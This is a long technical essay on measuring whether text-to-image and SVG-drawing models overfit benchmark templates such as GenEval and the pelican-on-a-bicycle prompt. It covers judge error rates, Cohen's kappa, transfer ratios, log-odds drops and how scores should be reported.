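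| Added concepts | SD 3.5 Medium, original | SD 3.5 Medium, reworded | DALL·E 3, original | DALL·E 3, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6 | 87.7 | 82.4 | 88.2 |
| 3 | 35.1 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 60.5 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 |
| 7 | 6.7 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 12.7 |

Rewording helped at every level, so a failure on a single wording is weak evidence that a model can't handle a structure. But scores still fell as prompts became more complex. Between one and seven added concepts, SD 3.5's score fell by 67 points with the original wording and by 75 points after rewording.

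Gan and colleagues suggest that the gains from rewording shrink on the most complex prompts because the models reach the limits of their ability. The scores don't clearly support this for SD 3.5. If they are treated as success rates, rewording roughly doubles the model's odds of success at every level from two added concepts to seven. Doubling the odds adds fewer points when the starting score is low, so rewording may have been about as useful on the hardest prompts as on the others.

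The benefit depended on the type of concept. Spatial relations and sizes gained more than 12 points on average in SD 3.5, but numbers improved little in any of the three models tested. Poor wording is therefore less likely to explain a wrong count than a wrong position.

GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the pictures, so part of the gain may come from pictures that GPT-4o tends to score highly, or from details the rewriting added. Prompts tuned for DALL·E 3 worked almost as well in SD 3.5 as prompts tuned for SD 3.5, so the improvements weren't specific to one image model, although GPT-4o judged the pictures from both.

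In the pelican set, a tester could write three versions of each negated prompt and three of its positive partner. If a model passed all the positive versions and failed all the negated ones, awkward wording would be an unlikely cause. Each version of a negated prompt must keep the negation, so "a pelican standing beside a bicycle" wouldn't work.

### Private and refreshed sets

Wu and colleagues argue that models can't do well on *ConceptMix* by memorising its prompts, because its generator can produce millions of different ones. But a developer can still train on prompts from a benchmark's generator, as Liu and colleagues did when they used GenEval's scripts to train Flow-GRPO.

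They did something similar with written text, training on 20,000 prompts that asked for a sign with particular words on it and testing on 1,000 others. Accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. The model got better at writing on signs, but the test didn't measure whether it also got better at writing on T-shirts or book covers.

Using fresh fillers at test time protects against memorised prompts, but only unfamiliar structures can reveal that a model has learned the template. A tester could publish a generator for negated and joined prompts and keep the colour swap private until publishing the results. Publishing a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the text) of the private prompts before testing would let readers confirm later that the tester hadn't changed them after seeing the scores.

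Private prompts are hard to keep private once a tester sends them to someone else's service. In November 2026, Willison reported that Claire Vo, who runs the product-planning service ChatPRD, had found requests for pelicans on bicycles among prompts from people abusing its free trial. Willison presumes these people were trying to identify the underlying model. A company that hosts a model could notice an unusual test prompt in the same way. It may promise not to train on customers' prompts, but outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps that promise.

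Another tactic is to contaminate the public examples. In *scosman/pelicans_riding_bicycles*, Willison (2026) approved of Steve Cosman's effort to publish wrongly labelled drawings, such as a bear on a snowboard under the heading "Pelican Riding a Bicycle #1". This might spoil a careless attempt to memorise the prompt, but it would not affect a developer that generated and checked its own training pictures.

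Willison has also added a new test, an animation in which Yonkers, a city next to New York, stands up as a giant robot and stomps around. It is much harder than the pelican, but he has already posted it on his blog with several models' results, so later models could train on it. It also has almost nothing in common with the pelican prompt, so if a model does well on one and badly on the other, the reason might just be that robots are harder to draw. A refreshed set is more informative if it keeps some of the old fillers and tests the old structures alongside the new ones.

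Held-out variants are easier to keep secret with open-weight models, because a tester can run the models on a private computer and reuse the same prompts. For hosted models, it is safer to write new variants after each release and treat them as public once used.

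## Judging whether a variant was satisfied

Testing a model on held-out variants requires a judge to decide whether each picture satisfies its prompt. If the judge makes more mistakes on one kind of prompt than on another, it can create a false gap between their scores or hide a real one.

Let p be the model's true success rate, s the share of correct pictures that the judge passes, and f the share of wrong pictures that it passes by mistake. Then

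reported score = p × s + (1 - p) × f

When training raises p, the reported score rises by only s - f times as much.

The human study in *NegT2IBench* provides measured values for these rates. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, checked the pictures one requirement at a time. On positive requirements, such as a wooden bench, it passed 95.7% of those the picture met and 18.6% of those it didn't. On negated requirements, with questions such as "is the bench non-wooden?", the rates were 85.5% and 42.4%. If training raised the actual success rate on both kinds by 20 points, the gains measured with this judge would be about 15 and 9 points. A tester could easily mistake that difference for template overfitting.

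The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B could instead hide a gap. With negated questions, it passed 91.4% of the requirements that pictures met and 63.6% of those they didn't. A model that actually satisfied 80% of positive requirements and 40% of negated ones would score about 82% and 75%.

### The GenEval audit

When GenEval came out, its automatic checker agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while Ghosh and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. Kamath and colleagues later audited the checker with 23,226 human annotations of images from eight models. Three people judged each image, answering one question about whether it matched the prompt and another about whether the objects were well formed, so that a badly drawn image could still count as correct. The table gives scores for the original, unexpanded prompts.

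| Model | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SD XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| SD 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores differed from human judgments by 2 or 3 points for the two oldest models and by 17.7 points for Gemini. People ranked Gemini first, but GenEval ranked it behind Bagel and Qwen-Image. Kamath and colleagues call this growing disagreement benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in the pictures, which no longer resemble those the checker handles well.

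GenEval's object detector was trained on COCO photographs, where people or chairs usually surround a dining table. When Bagel correctly drew a dining table on its own, the detector labelled it a bench, and GenEval failed the image. GenEval also failed Bagel's correct image of "a toothbrush above a bus" because the detector labelled the toothbrush in the air a bird.

The colour check covers the background with grey and uses CLIP to classify the object's colour. If the object has holes, the background can show through them and cause a wrong classification. The position check compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects and requires a minimum distance between them. A suitcase under a table lies largely inside the table's box, so a correct picture would probably fail.

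These faults affect some templates more than others. The position rule has no effect on counting prompts, for example, so part of the difference between GenEval's categories may come from the checker. Training with this checker as the reward would also favour pictures with well-separated objects, whether or not the model got better at placing objects under tables.

The gap could have grown without any change in the checker's error rates. A checker that always passed 80% of correct pictures and 19% of wrong ones would give SD 2.1 a score of about 45 and Gemini about 76, close to what GenEval reported. For a weak model, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. A strong model produces few wrong pictures for the checker to pass by mistake, so most of the errors are correct pictures that it failed.

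At the same rates, Bagel and Qwen-Image would score about 6 points lower than they did on GenEval, so the checker does seem to favour some models' pictures over others'. One possible reason is training on pictures that suit the checker, but the audit didn't test this.

### One question per prompt or one per atom

Many newer judges use a vision-language model to answer questions about the picture. VQAScore is the probability that the model answers "Yes" to "Does this image show {prompt}?" TIFA uses a language model to turn the prompt into several questions and reports the share that the vision-language model answers as expected. The language model can leave out part of a long prompt, and TIFA gives an uncertain answer the same weight as a confident one.

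Kamath and colleagues designed Soft-TIFA for GenEval 2 to avoid both problems. It uses the benchmark's templates to write one question per atom, then averages the probabilities of the correct answers:

score = mean of P(correct answer to question i), for i = 1 to N

N is the number of atoms. Suppose the prompt is "two metal toys" and the picture shows three. The judge might give a probability of 0.02 to the answer "two", 0.98 to "metal" and 0.99 to the presence of toys. The two kinds of mean are

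arithmetic mean = (0.02 + 0.98 + 0.99) / 3 ≈ 0.66

geometric mean = (0.02 × 0.98 × 0.99)^(1/3) ≈ 0.27

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean is closer to a judgment of whether the whole prompt was satisfied, because one very low probability lowers it sharply.

This effect weakens as prompts get longer. With one atom at 0.02 and nine at 0.98, the geometric mean is 0.66, although a person would fail that picture too. Comparing a three-atom template with a ten-atom variant could therefore understate the drop. The problem is smaller when the judge gives a wrong atom a probability very close to zero. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, a seven-atom picture had two wrong counts, the judge gave each a probability below one in ten million, and the geometric mean was 0.01.

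Kamath and colleagues compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen wrong one. With Qwen3-VL answering the questions, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. With the older Qwen2-VL, VQAScore fell to 87.0% but Soft-TIFA only to 93.0%, which suggests that separate questions hold up better as image models change. With GPT-4o, however, VQAScore scored slightly higher than Soft-TIFA, 91.2% to 90.6%.

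A judge with a high AUROC can still be seriously inaccurate on one kind of atom. Soft-TIFA gave verbs such as "chasing" an average score of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0. Its scores for the other skills were much closer to human judgment. A tester who changed "a sheep behind a pig" to "a sheep chasing a pig" or "a sheep riding a pig" might therefore see a large drop that came mostly from the judge.

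### Questions that contain a negation

The effect of negation on judges is easiest to see with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

In the NegT2IBench study, 36 annotators labelled 600 images, three per image, and accepted 206. Qwen3-VL-32B, using positive questions, accepted 201 and agreed with the human majority on 531 of the 600 (88.5%). Two judges accepting images independently at those rates would agree about 55.2% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.885 - 0.552) / (1 - 0.552) ≈ 0.74, or 74 on the 100-point scale below.

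A useless judge can still have high raw agreement with people. An older model, mPLUG, agreed with people on 68.8% of images, but its kappa was only 16. It rated more than 90% of the images as failures, and a judge that rated all of them as failures would have agreed with people 65.7% of the time.

The study questioned eight judges in three ways: one question about the whole prompt, one positive question per requirement, and the same per-requirement questions with the negated requirements phrased negatively. The last column shows how often a judge changed its answer between "is the bench wooden?" and "is the bench non-wooden?", which a consistent judge would do every time.

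| Judge | Kappa, whole prompt | Kappa, positive questions | Kappa, negated questions | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2 | 74.3 | 66.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2 | 69.7 | 54.1 | 62.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.4 | 69.5 | 52.6 | 51.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.3 | 69.0 | 50.2 | 58.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 25.2 | 59.7 | 41.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 | 52.8 | 44.3 | 40.7 |
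| VQAScore | 33.6 | 49.9 | 48.6 | 80.0 |
| mPLUG | 7.9 | 16.0 | 10.1 | 46.3 |

Negated questions lowered every judge's kappa by 1.3 to 18.8 points. The effect on negated prompts alone must be larger, because about a quarter of the images came from prompts without negation, whose questions stayed the same. Even the larger InternVL3.5-38B lost 16.9 points.

The direction of the error also varied between the judge models. People accepted 34.3% of the images. Switching to negated questions raised Qwen3-VL-8B's acceptance rate from 32.8% to 44.5% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 24.5% to 14.7%. The same change in wording could make an image generator look better or worse at negation, depending on the judge.

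The remedy is to ask only positive questions and invert the answer where the prompt contains a negation. For "a non-wooden bench", the judge first checks that the picture shows a bench, then answers "is the bench wooden?" The picture passes if the answer is "no".

Inverting the judge's answer doesn't remove its errors. A judge that often fails to recognise wood will wrongly fail wooden benches on the positive prompt and wrongly pass them on the negated one. These errors cancel out when the positive and negated scores are added, provided the generator draws the same benches for both prompts. Every "yes" then passes the positive prompt and every "no" passes the negated one, so the total is 100% however poor the judge is at recognising wood. If the generator does respond to negation, a poor judge brings the total closer to 100%, which understates the response.

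Choosing thresholds is still a problem with positive questions. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* used only positive descriptions, but its automatic labels for how models handled each pair of prompts matched human labels only 42% of the time, with a kappa of 9. Most mismatches were pairs where people saw the concept in both pictures but the checkers' scores were too low for a definite label. The researchers set the thresholds by hand, and when they tried other values, the share of pairs without a definite label ranged from 10% to 97%.

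People find some of these judgments difficult too. In the NegT2IBench study, all three annotators agreed on 88.3% of positive requirements but only 70.2% of negated ones, even though the questions about both were phrased positively. Negation may not explain the whole gap, because the positive requirements include easy checks for whether an object is present. Evaluations should therefore compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, separately for each kind of prompt.

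### Cases a detector leaves undecided

NegT2IBench's judge uses object detectors and geometric rules instead of questions, so question wording can't affect its verdicts. Its kappa was 72.0, close to the best vision-language model's 74.3. Drift in GenEval's checker is therefore not a reason to reject detectors in general, but the rules applied to their output have to handle unclear images.

Size can be as unclear as depth. NegT2IBench counts one object as bigger only if it covers at least 5% more of the picture than the other. If neither does, the case is undecided and, as with depth, only the negated statement passes. Undecided cases made up 19.0% of all passes on negated relations, and most of them involved depth.

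How undecided cases are scored can change a result substantially. Of the 30,335 negated depth statements the detector could check, 59% passed when undecided cases counted as passes. Counting them as failures would reduce that to 26%, and excluding them would give 39%. Reporting all three figures would show readers how much the result depends on the scoring rule.

The colour rule counts an object as having every colour that scores within a small margin of the top one. A cup on the border between red and orange can therefore pass as "a red cup" and fail as "a non-red cup". Unclear colours raise the positive score and lower the negated one, while unclear depth does the reverse. This may partly explain why scores drop sharply for negated colours but rise slightly for negated depth.

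Rules and thresholds can matter more than the detector. On 140 images with clear human verdicts, new relation rules raised kappa from 56 to 73 with the same detector. The researchers fitted the new thresholds to those images, so the improvement would probably be smaller on other images.

None of these rules can determine whether a pelican is riding a bicycle. NegT2IBench leaves out actions such as holding and riding, so people or a vision-language model would need to judge the action in the pelican variants.

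### Judging SVG drawings

SVG drawings are harder to judge automatically because most automatic judges were trained mainly on photographs. In *SVG-Score*, Cipriano, Zini and colleagues (2026) changed the captions of 200 SVGs to give the wrong colour, number or spatial relation. CLIP's score barely moved when the number or relation was wrong and fell only a little when the colour was wrong. It fell much further when plain coloured circles replaced the drawing. Qwen3-VL-8B detected the caption errors more often, but it was much less sensitive to wrong numbers and relations in black-and-white drawings.

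The researchers then collected 12,957 human ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well SVGs matched their captions. The table compares several judges' scores with a held-out part of these ratings. Rank correlation would be 100 if a judge ranked all the drawings in the same order as people did. The last column gives the share of pairs of drawings with the same caption that the judge ranked in the same order as people did.

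| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 42.9 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.8 | 76.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on human ratings | 74.9 | 79.6 |

Castillo used GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to help evaluate the drawings in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, as Willison noted. In SVG-Score, Luna ordered about three quarters of pairs correctly, which is much better than guessing but still leaves many mistakes. Its accuracy on the pelican grid could be lower, because most captions in SVG-Score came with several drawings made for other captions, and those are easier to tell apart than two recognisable pelicans. But Castillo asked for separate ratings of the animal, the vehicle and the action, which may be easier than one overall rating. Finding out how accurate Luna was on the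 grid would require human ratings of the pelican drawings.

A drawing method can also exploit its judge. CLIPDraw adjusts the lines of a drawing to raise its CLIP score. On the hardest captions, a CLIP judge that Cipriano and colleagues had adapted to SVG ranked CLIPDraw second of 16 systems, ahead of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash. But CLIPDraw's drawings were abstract strokes, which the judge trained on human ratings scored at 1.28 out of 5 on average. Developers who use a judge as a training reward need a different kind of judge for the test.

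Even the best judge in SVG-Score has not been checked separately on negated prompts or reversed roles. It also gives each drawing one overall rating, so a low score doesn't show whether the model reversed the roles or drew a bad bicycle.

### Checking the judge on each kind of prompt

A judge needs human labels for every kind of variant it will score. For the five structures in the pelican set, a reasonable minimum would be 200 randomly chosen pictures per structure, drawn by several models. Three people would check each picture against its requirements, using positively worded questions, without knowing which model drew it or how the judge scored it. That is 3,000 checks, far fewer than in the GenEval audit. If half the pictures in a structure were correct and the judge passed 85% of those, the margin of error on that rate would be about 7 percentage points.

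The labels can also help choose the judge. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) labelled 400 pictures for each of its six measures and compared four candidate judges, whose kappas ranged from 47 to 81. A tester who picks the best judge this way should measure its agreement again on new pictures, because its high agreement may be partly due to chance.

An overall figure for agreement between the judge and people can hide weaker agreement on some kinds of prompt. The judge in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) had a rank correlation of 87 with people across 500 pictures, but agreement was weaker on prompts that depended on written text. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that its judge's scores followed human ratings well on relevance to the prompt but were too lenient on visual defects such as unreadable text. For the pelican set, testers should report kappa, wrongly passed pictures and wrongly failed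 pictures separately for each structure, alongside the agreement between annotators.

A second automatic judge is useful but can't replace the human labels. In *Blending Concepts* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 ranked the top five image models identically, and in *KnowVis* (2026) no model moved more than two places when the judge changed. Both benchmarks also compared their judges with people, which is necessary because two judges can agree and still share a weakness, such as difficulty with negations such as "non-wooden".

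A tester can estimate the true gain by dividing the reported gain by s - f, where s is the share of correct pictures the judge accepts and f is the share of wrong pictures it accepts. For Qwen3-VL-32B, s - f was 0.77 for positive requirements and 0.43 for negated ones, so reported gains of 15.4 and 8.6 points would both give an estimated true gain of 20 points. The correction assumes that s and f stay the same during training. Training against a judge can increase the share of wrong pictures that it accepts, so testers should label samples from both before and after training.

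## Reading a template score as evidence of capability

Even when the judge makes no mistakes, a score measures performance only on the prompts in the test. A reader who goes from "this model satisfies 90% of GenEval's prompts" to "this model can draw what people ask for" has to assume that GenEval's prompts represent people's requests.

How closely a template must match the requests a model will receive depends on the decision. A template used to estimate how often a model will succeed needs to be about as hard as those requests, while one used to choose between two models only needs to rank them in the same order as the requests would.

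The scores in *NegT2IBench* allow a check of the second condition. Ranking its eleven model configurations by their scores on one positive statement gives nearly the same order as ranking them on two positive statements (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order and -1 the reverse). Between one positive and one negated statement, the correlation is -0.40. With only eleven configurations, this negative correlation could be chance, and part of it is built in, because models that score higher on positive prompts have more room to drop under negation. Still, scores on the simple positive prompts predicted how well models would handle a second positive statement but not how well they would handle a negated one.

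The mix of requests matters too. If q is the share of requests that contain a negation, then

expected success = (1 - q) × positive score + q × negated score

FLUX.2-klein-9B satisfies 72.8% of prompts with one positive statement and 29.0% of those with one negated statement. Janus-Pro-7B satisfies 55.2% and 54.8%, respectively. FLUX.2-klein is therefore the better choice when fewer than about 41% of requests contain a negation. Most people probably negate far fewer of their prompts than that, so choosing by the positive score would give them the right model, even though that score is a very poor guide to performance on negated prompts.

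### The transfer ratio

When scores exist from before and after training, the transfer ratio shows how much of the gain carried over:

transfer ratio = gain on structural variants / gain on the trained template

The near-copies of GenEval prompts in BLIP3o-60k provide a real case. In *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models*, including them raised the GenEval score by 4.07 points and lowered the DPG-Bench score by 0.05, so the ratio is

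-0.05 / 4.07 ≈ -0.01

That is about zero, but the two benchmarks use different scales, so a ratio of 1 isn't the natural comparison. A better comparison is with the paper's main reconstruction experiments, which left out BLIP3o-60k and trained the models to redraw pictures without captions. The models couldn't have learned GenEval's wording from that training.

| Model | GenEval gain | DPG-Bench gain | Transfer ratio |
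|---|---|---|---|
| Harmon | 12.8 | 6.28 | 0.49 |
| Show-o | 6.1 | 2.73 | 0.45 |
| BAGEL | 3.6 | 1.26 | 0.35 |
| OpenUni | 12.2 | 3.73 | 0.31 |

At these rates, the 4.07 points that the near-copies added on GenEval should have come with 1.2 to 2 points on DPG-Bench, but they came with none. The rest of BLIP3o-60k raised GenEval by 7.98 points and DPG-Bench by 4.31, a ratio of 0.54, so the problem is limited to the near-copies.

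DPG-Bench is an imperfect set of variants, though, because its long descriptions differ from GenEval's prompts in length, vocabulary and scoring as well as structure. The ratio therefore can't show which difference stopped the gain from carrying over. BLIP3o-60k also contains dense prompts that suit DPG-Bench. Removing the near-copies gives those prompts a larger share of the training, which could hide a small benefit from the near-copies. Neither benchmark tests negation much, so the ratio provides no evidence about negated prompts.

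Within a single training run, the ratio of the gain on compound prompts to the gain on the simpler template can vary widely by prompt structure. In the tests of Flow-GRPO, accuracy rose by 44 points on prompts with one count of unfamiliar objects but by only 6 on prompts with two counts, a ratio of 0.14. On prompts that combined a colour with a position, it rose by 59 points, compared with a published gain of 75 on GenEval's position template. That ratio is about 0.8, although the two gains were measured with different checkers. Averaging across structures would have hidden the failure on prompts with two counts.

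The Flow-GRPO figures also show that the ratio can exceed 1 for ordinary reasons. If success on each of two counts had been independent, accuracy on both together would have risen from 23% to 84%, a gain of 61 points and a ratio of 1.4. The observed ratio of 0.14 is a tenth of that, a larger shortfall than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

Ratios become useless when the gain on the template is small. If a score rises by one point with a margin of error of two points, dividing by that gain can produce almost any number. Testers should publish both gains alongside the ratio.

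### Comparing models without an earlier version

Outsiders usually have only the finished model, but they can still test whether its score drops more on the variants than those of other models with similar template scores. Castillo's regression similarly compared each lab with the average lab. Neither comparison can detect the effects of training that all the models share.

*Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* separately lists models trained on GPT-4o data. The table shows three of them alongside three other models that score near 0.80 on GenEval.

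| Model | Listed as trained on GPT-4o data | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | no | 0.79 | 84.03 |
| Janus-Pro | no | 0.80 | 84.33 |
| SANA-1.5 | no | 0.81 | 84.70 |
| OmniGen2 | yes | 0.80 | 83.57 |
| BLIP3-o | yes | 0.83 | 80.73 |
| Ovis-U1 | yes | 0.89 | 83.72 |

The three models trained on GPT-4o data score lower on DPG-Bench than the other three, but about as high or higher on GenEval. Template overfitting would produce this pattern, and BLIP3-o, whose training set contained the near-copies, has the lowest DPG-Bench score. But people judged that BLIP3-o followed DPG-Bench prompts better than Janus-Pro did, so the automatic scoring may account for some of the gap. Harmon scored 0.90 on GenEval and 88.15 on DPG-Bench after reconstruction training and training on GPT-4o data, so such data doesn't prevent a high DPG-Bench score. The models also differ in size and design.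 A comparison like this is mainly useful for deciding which models to test more carefully.

### Why raw drops mislead

Percentage points are an awkward unit for comparing drops. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles a model's failures, while a fall from 60% to 55% increases them by an eighth. Log-odds put the two on a more even footing:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 - p))

where p is the success rate. On this scale, falling from 95% to 90% is as large a drop as falling from 60% to about 42%.

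For FLUX.2-klein-9B, the drop from positive to negated statements is

ln(0.728 / 0.272) - ln(0.290 / 0.710) ≈ 0.98 - (-0.90) = 1.88

and for Janus-Pro-7B it is

ln(0.552 / 0.448) - ln(0.548 / 0.452) ≈ 0.21 - 0.19 = 0.02

The contrast in log-odds is as stark as it was in points (43.8 and 0.4). Log-odds correct for the compression of differences near 0% and 100%, but better models can still show larger drops. If a model ignores "non" and always draws the right objects, its negated score is 1 - p, where p is its positive score, so its drop in log-odds is twice the log-odds of its positive score.

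| Model | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds | Drop expected if the model ignored negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 43.8 | 1.88 | 1.97 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 33.7 | 1.47 | 2.34 |
| Qwen-Image | 32.3 | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 18.5 | 0.77 | 1.43 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

These figures are consistent with the sums of the positive and negated scores. FLUX.2-klein's drop is within the margin of error (about 0.14) of the expected drop, while Janus-Pro's is 0.40 smaller than expected. FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image lose almost the same number of points, but FLUX.2-dev's drop is much smaller than expected and Qwen-Image's is close to the expected size.

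The same effect appears across categories, where *NegT2IBench* reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between positive accuracy and the size of the drop.

These scores don't establish overfitting. FLUX.2-klein may have scored 72.8% on positive statements and 29.0% on negated ones because it trained heavily on positive templates, or because it draws colours and materials well but never learned negation. Janus-Pro's tiny drop doesn't rule out overfitting either, because a model that started at 40% on positive statements and 55% on negated ones, then improved only on the positive ones, could finish with the same scores.

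### What the pelican test still measures

The pelican prompt became popular partly because it seemed to measure much more than drawing. At the end of 2025, Willison wrote that models that drew better pelicans appeared to be better overall, a pattern he had noticed while preparing a talk in the middle of that year and couldn't explain. For the talk, he had GPT-4.1 mini choose the better of two drawings in 500 match-ups among about 30 pelicans, then converted the results into chess-style ratings. The ratings compared pelicans only with other pelicans, so they couldn't show how strongly pelican quality was linked to overall ability.

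In April 2026, after Qwen's laptop model beat Claude Opus 4.7, Willison said even that loose connection had broken. Three months later, he called it "mostly severed" in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026). GLM-5.2 was drawing better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but he didn't believe it was as capable as Fable. He told readers not to compare models by their pelicans. His main objection was that the test doesn't measure whether a model can use tools reliably as a conversation grows longer, the ability he considers most important in current models.

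A correlation like this can weaken even if no one trains a model for the test. In an invented example, the quality of a pelican drawing depends on the model's general ability plus unrelated variation, and quality and ability have a correlation of 0.8 across all models. Among models whose abilities vary only a third as much, with the same unrelated variation, the correlation falls to about 0.4. The early pelican drawings came from models that differed widely in quality, and the leading models of 2026 may be too similar for one drawing to distinguish them.

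Large differences in capability still show up in template results. Mistral Large 3 drew what Willison called a terrible pelican and scored 9 on the general index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Its successor, Mistral Large 4, drew a good one and scored 38.

By September 2026, Willison found comparisons within a model family most useful, particularly between reasoning settings. Claude Fable 5.1 showed no reasoning at its low and medium settings, where a pelican cost about 10 cents. At the maximum setting, a pelican cost $3.30 and was the best he had seen from an Anthropic model. In his comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's winning pelicans cost as little as 9.55 cents.

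Comparing settings has an advantage he doesn't mention. Extra practice on pelicans could explain a difference between two releases, even from the same lab, but it can't by itself explain why one setting does better than another, because the same trained model makes every drawing.

Comparing drawings across models or reasoning settings doesn't reliably measure general ability. Meta's Muse Ember drew pelicans about as well as Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much, and Willison found that Ember's higher reasoning settings didn't consistently produce better ones. There was only one drawing per setting, so some of these results could be luck.

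There is a good case for keeping small tests but claiming less from them. In April, Willison pointed out that anyone who needed an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle would do better with Qwen than with Opus 4.7. That conclusion holds whether or not the pelican test predicts performance on other prompts. Similarly, a shop that needs thousands of pictures like "a photo of a red cup" can use GenEval's colour score, provided the checker is accurate, and should benefit if the model has trained on exactly that template.

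A small test can also quickly show whether a model works at all. Willison uses his pelican prompt to confirm that a model can write valid SVG and has a basic grasp of geometry. He finds this more informative for small models that run on a laptop. The prompt also gives him a rough idea of cost. Kimi K3's pelican, for example, cost 25 cents and took 16,658 output tokens, 13,241 of them for reasoning.

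A good score is best read narrowly, as evidence that the model can draw what the prompt describes. That reading holds even if a lab has trained on the prompt, but the score would then not support a claim about drawing in general or overall ability. Failure is more informative about drawing than success is, since a model that can't draw a recognisable pelican will probably struggle with a pelican, a bicycle and two otters. Failure is still poor evidence about abilities such as programming, as Opus 4.7's misshapen bicycle frame showed.

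### How to report the scores

Reports should give a score for every prompt structure. In *NegT2IBench*, Janus-Pro-7B and FLUX.2-klein-9B tie at 26.6% overall, although they differ by nearly 26 points on a single negated statement. Someone who saw only the overall score would think the models were interchangeable.

A benchmark report should give a model's score on its worst prompt structure alongside its mean score. BLIP3-o NEXT, FLUX.2-dev and HunyuanImage-2.1 have overall scores of 31.4%, 31.3% and 30.3%. All three do worst on prompts with two positive and two negated statements, where HunyuanImage-2.1 scores highest at 8.4%, followed by FLUX.2-dev at 6.4% and BLIP3-o NEXT at 6.2%. These prompts are also the longest, so the report should include scores on shorter negated prompts to help separate the effect of negation from that of length.

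The lowest of several scores also tends to be low partly by chance. In the pelican set, with 144 drawings for each of five structures, a model with a 50% chance of satisfying each prompt would have a lowest score of about 45% on average. Before calling a structure a weakness, a tester should test it again on new prompts.

Every score needs a confidence interval. In *NegT2IBench*, the margins of error are about 0.7 points for overall scores and 2 points for each structure, so the top three models can't be separated by overall score, and HunyuanImage's lead on the hardest prompts is borderline. The interval must also account for correlation between images of the same prompt, which may succeed or fail together. If that correlation is 0.5, the margin for 144 images from 48 prompts grows from about 8 points to about 12.

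Intervals are even more important for transfer ratios. If the template gained 40 points and a variant gained 10, each with a margin of error of 12 points, the ratio is 0.25 but could plausibly lie between about -0.05 and 0.55. This shows that the variant gained less than the template, but not that it gained nothing.

A score also depends on how many attempts are counted. *NegT2IBench* distinguishes the share of images that pass from the share of prompts for which at least one of four images passes. The second figure is never lower than the first, and it measures whether a model can succeed within four attempts rather than how often it succeeds, so a report should state which one it gives.

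Developers should disclose their training prompts, or at least the templates used in them. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* sets a useful example by reporting Harmon's results with GPT-4o data (0.90 on GenEval) and without it (0.86). A company that won't publish its prompts can still state whether it trained on the benchmark's templates, used the benchmark's prompt generator, or used the benchmark's checker to reward the model.
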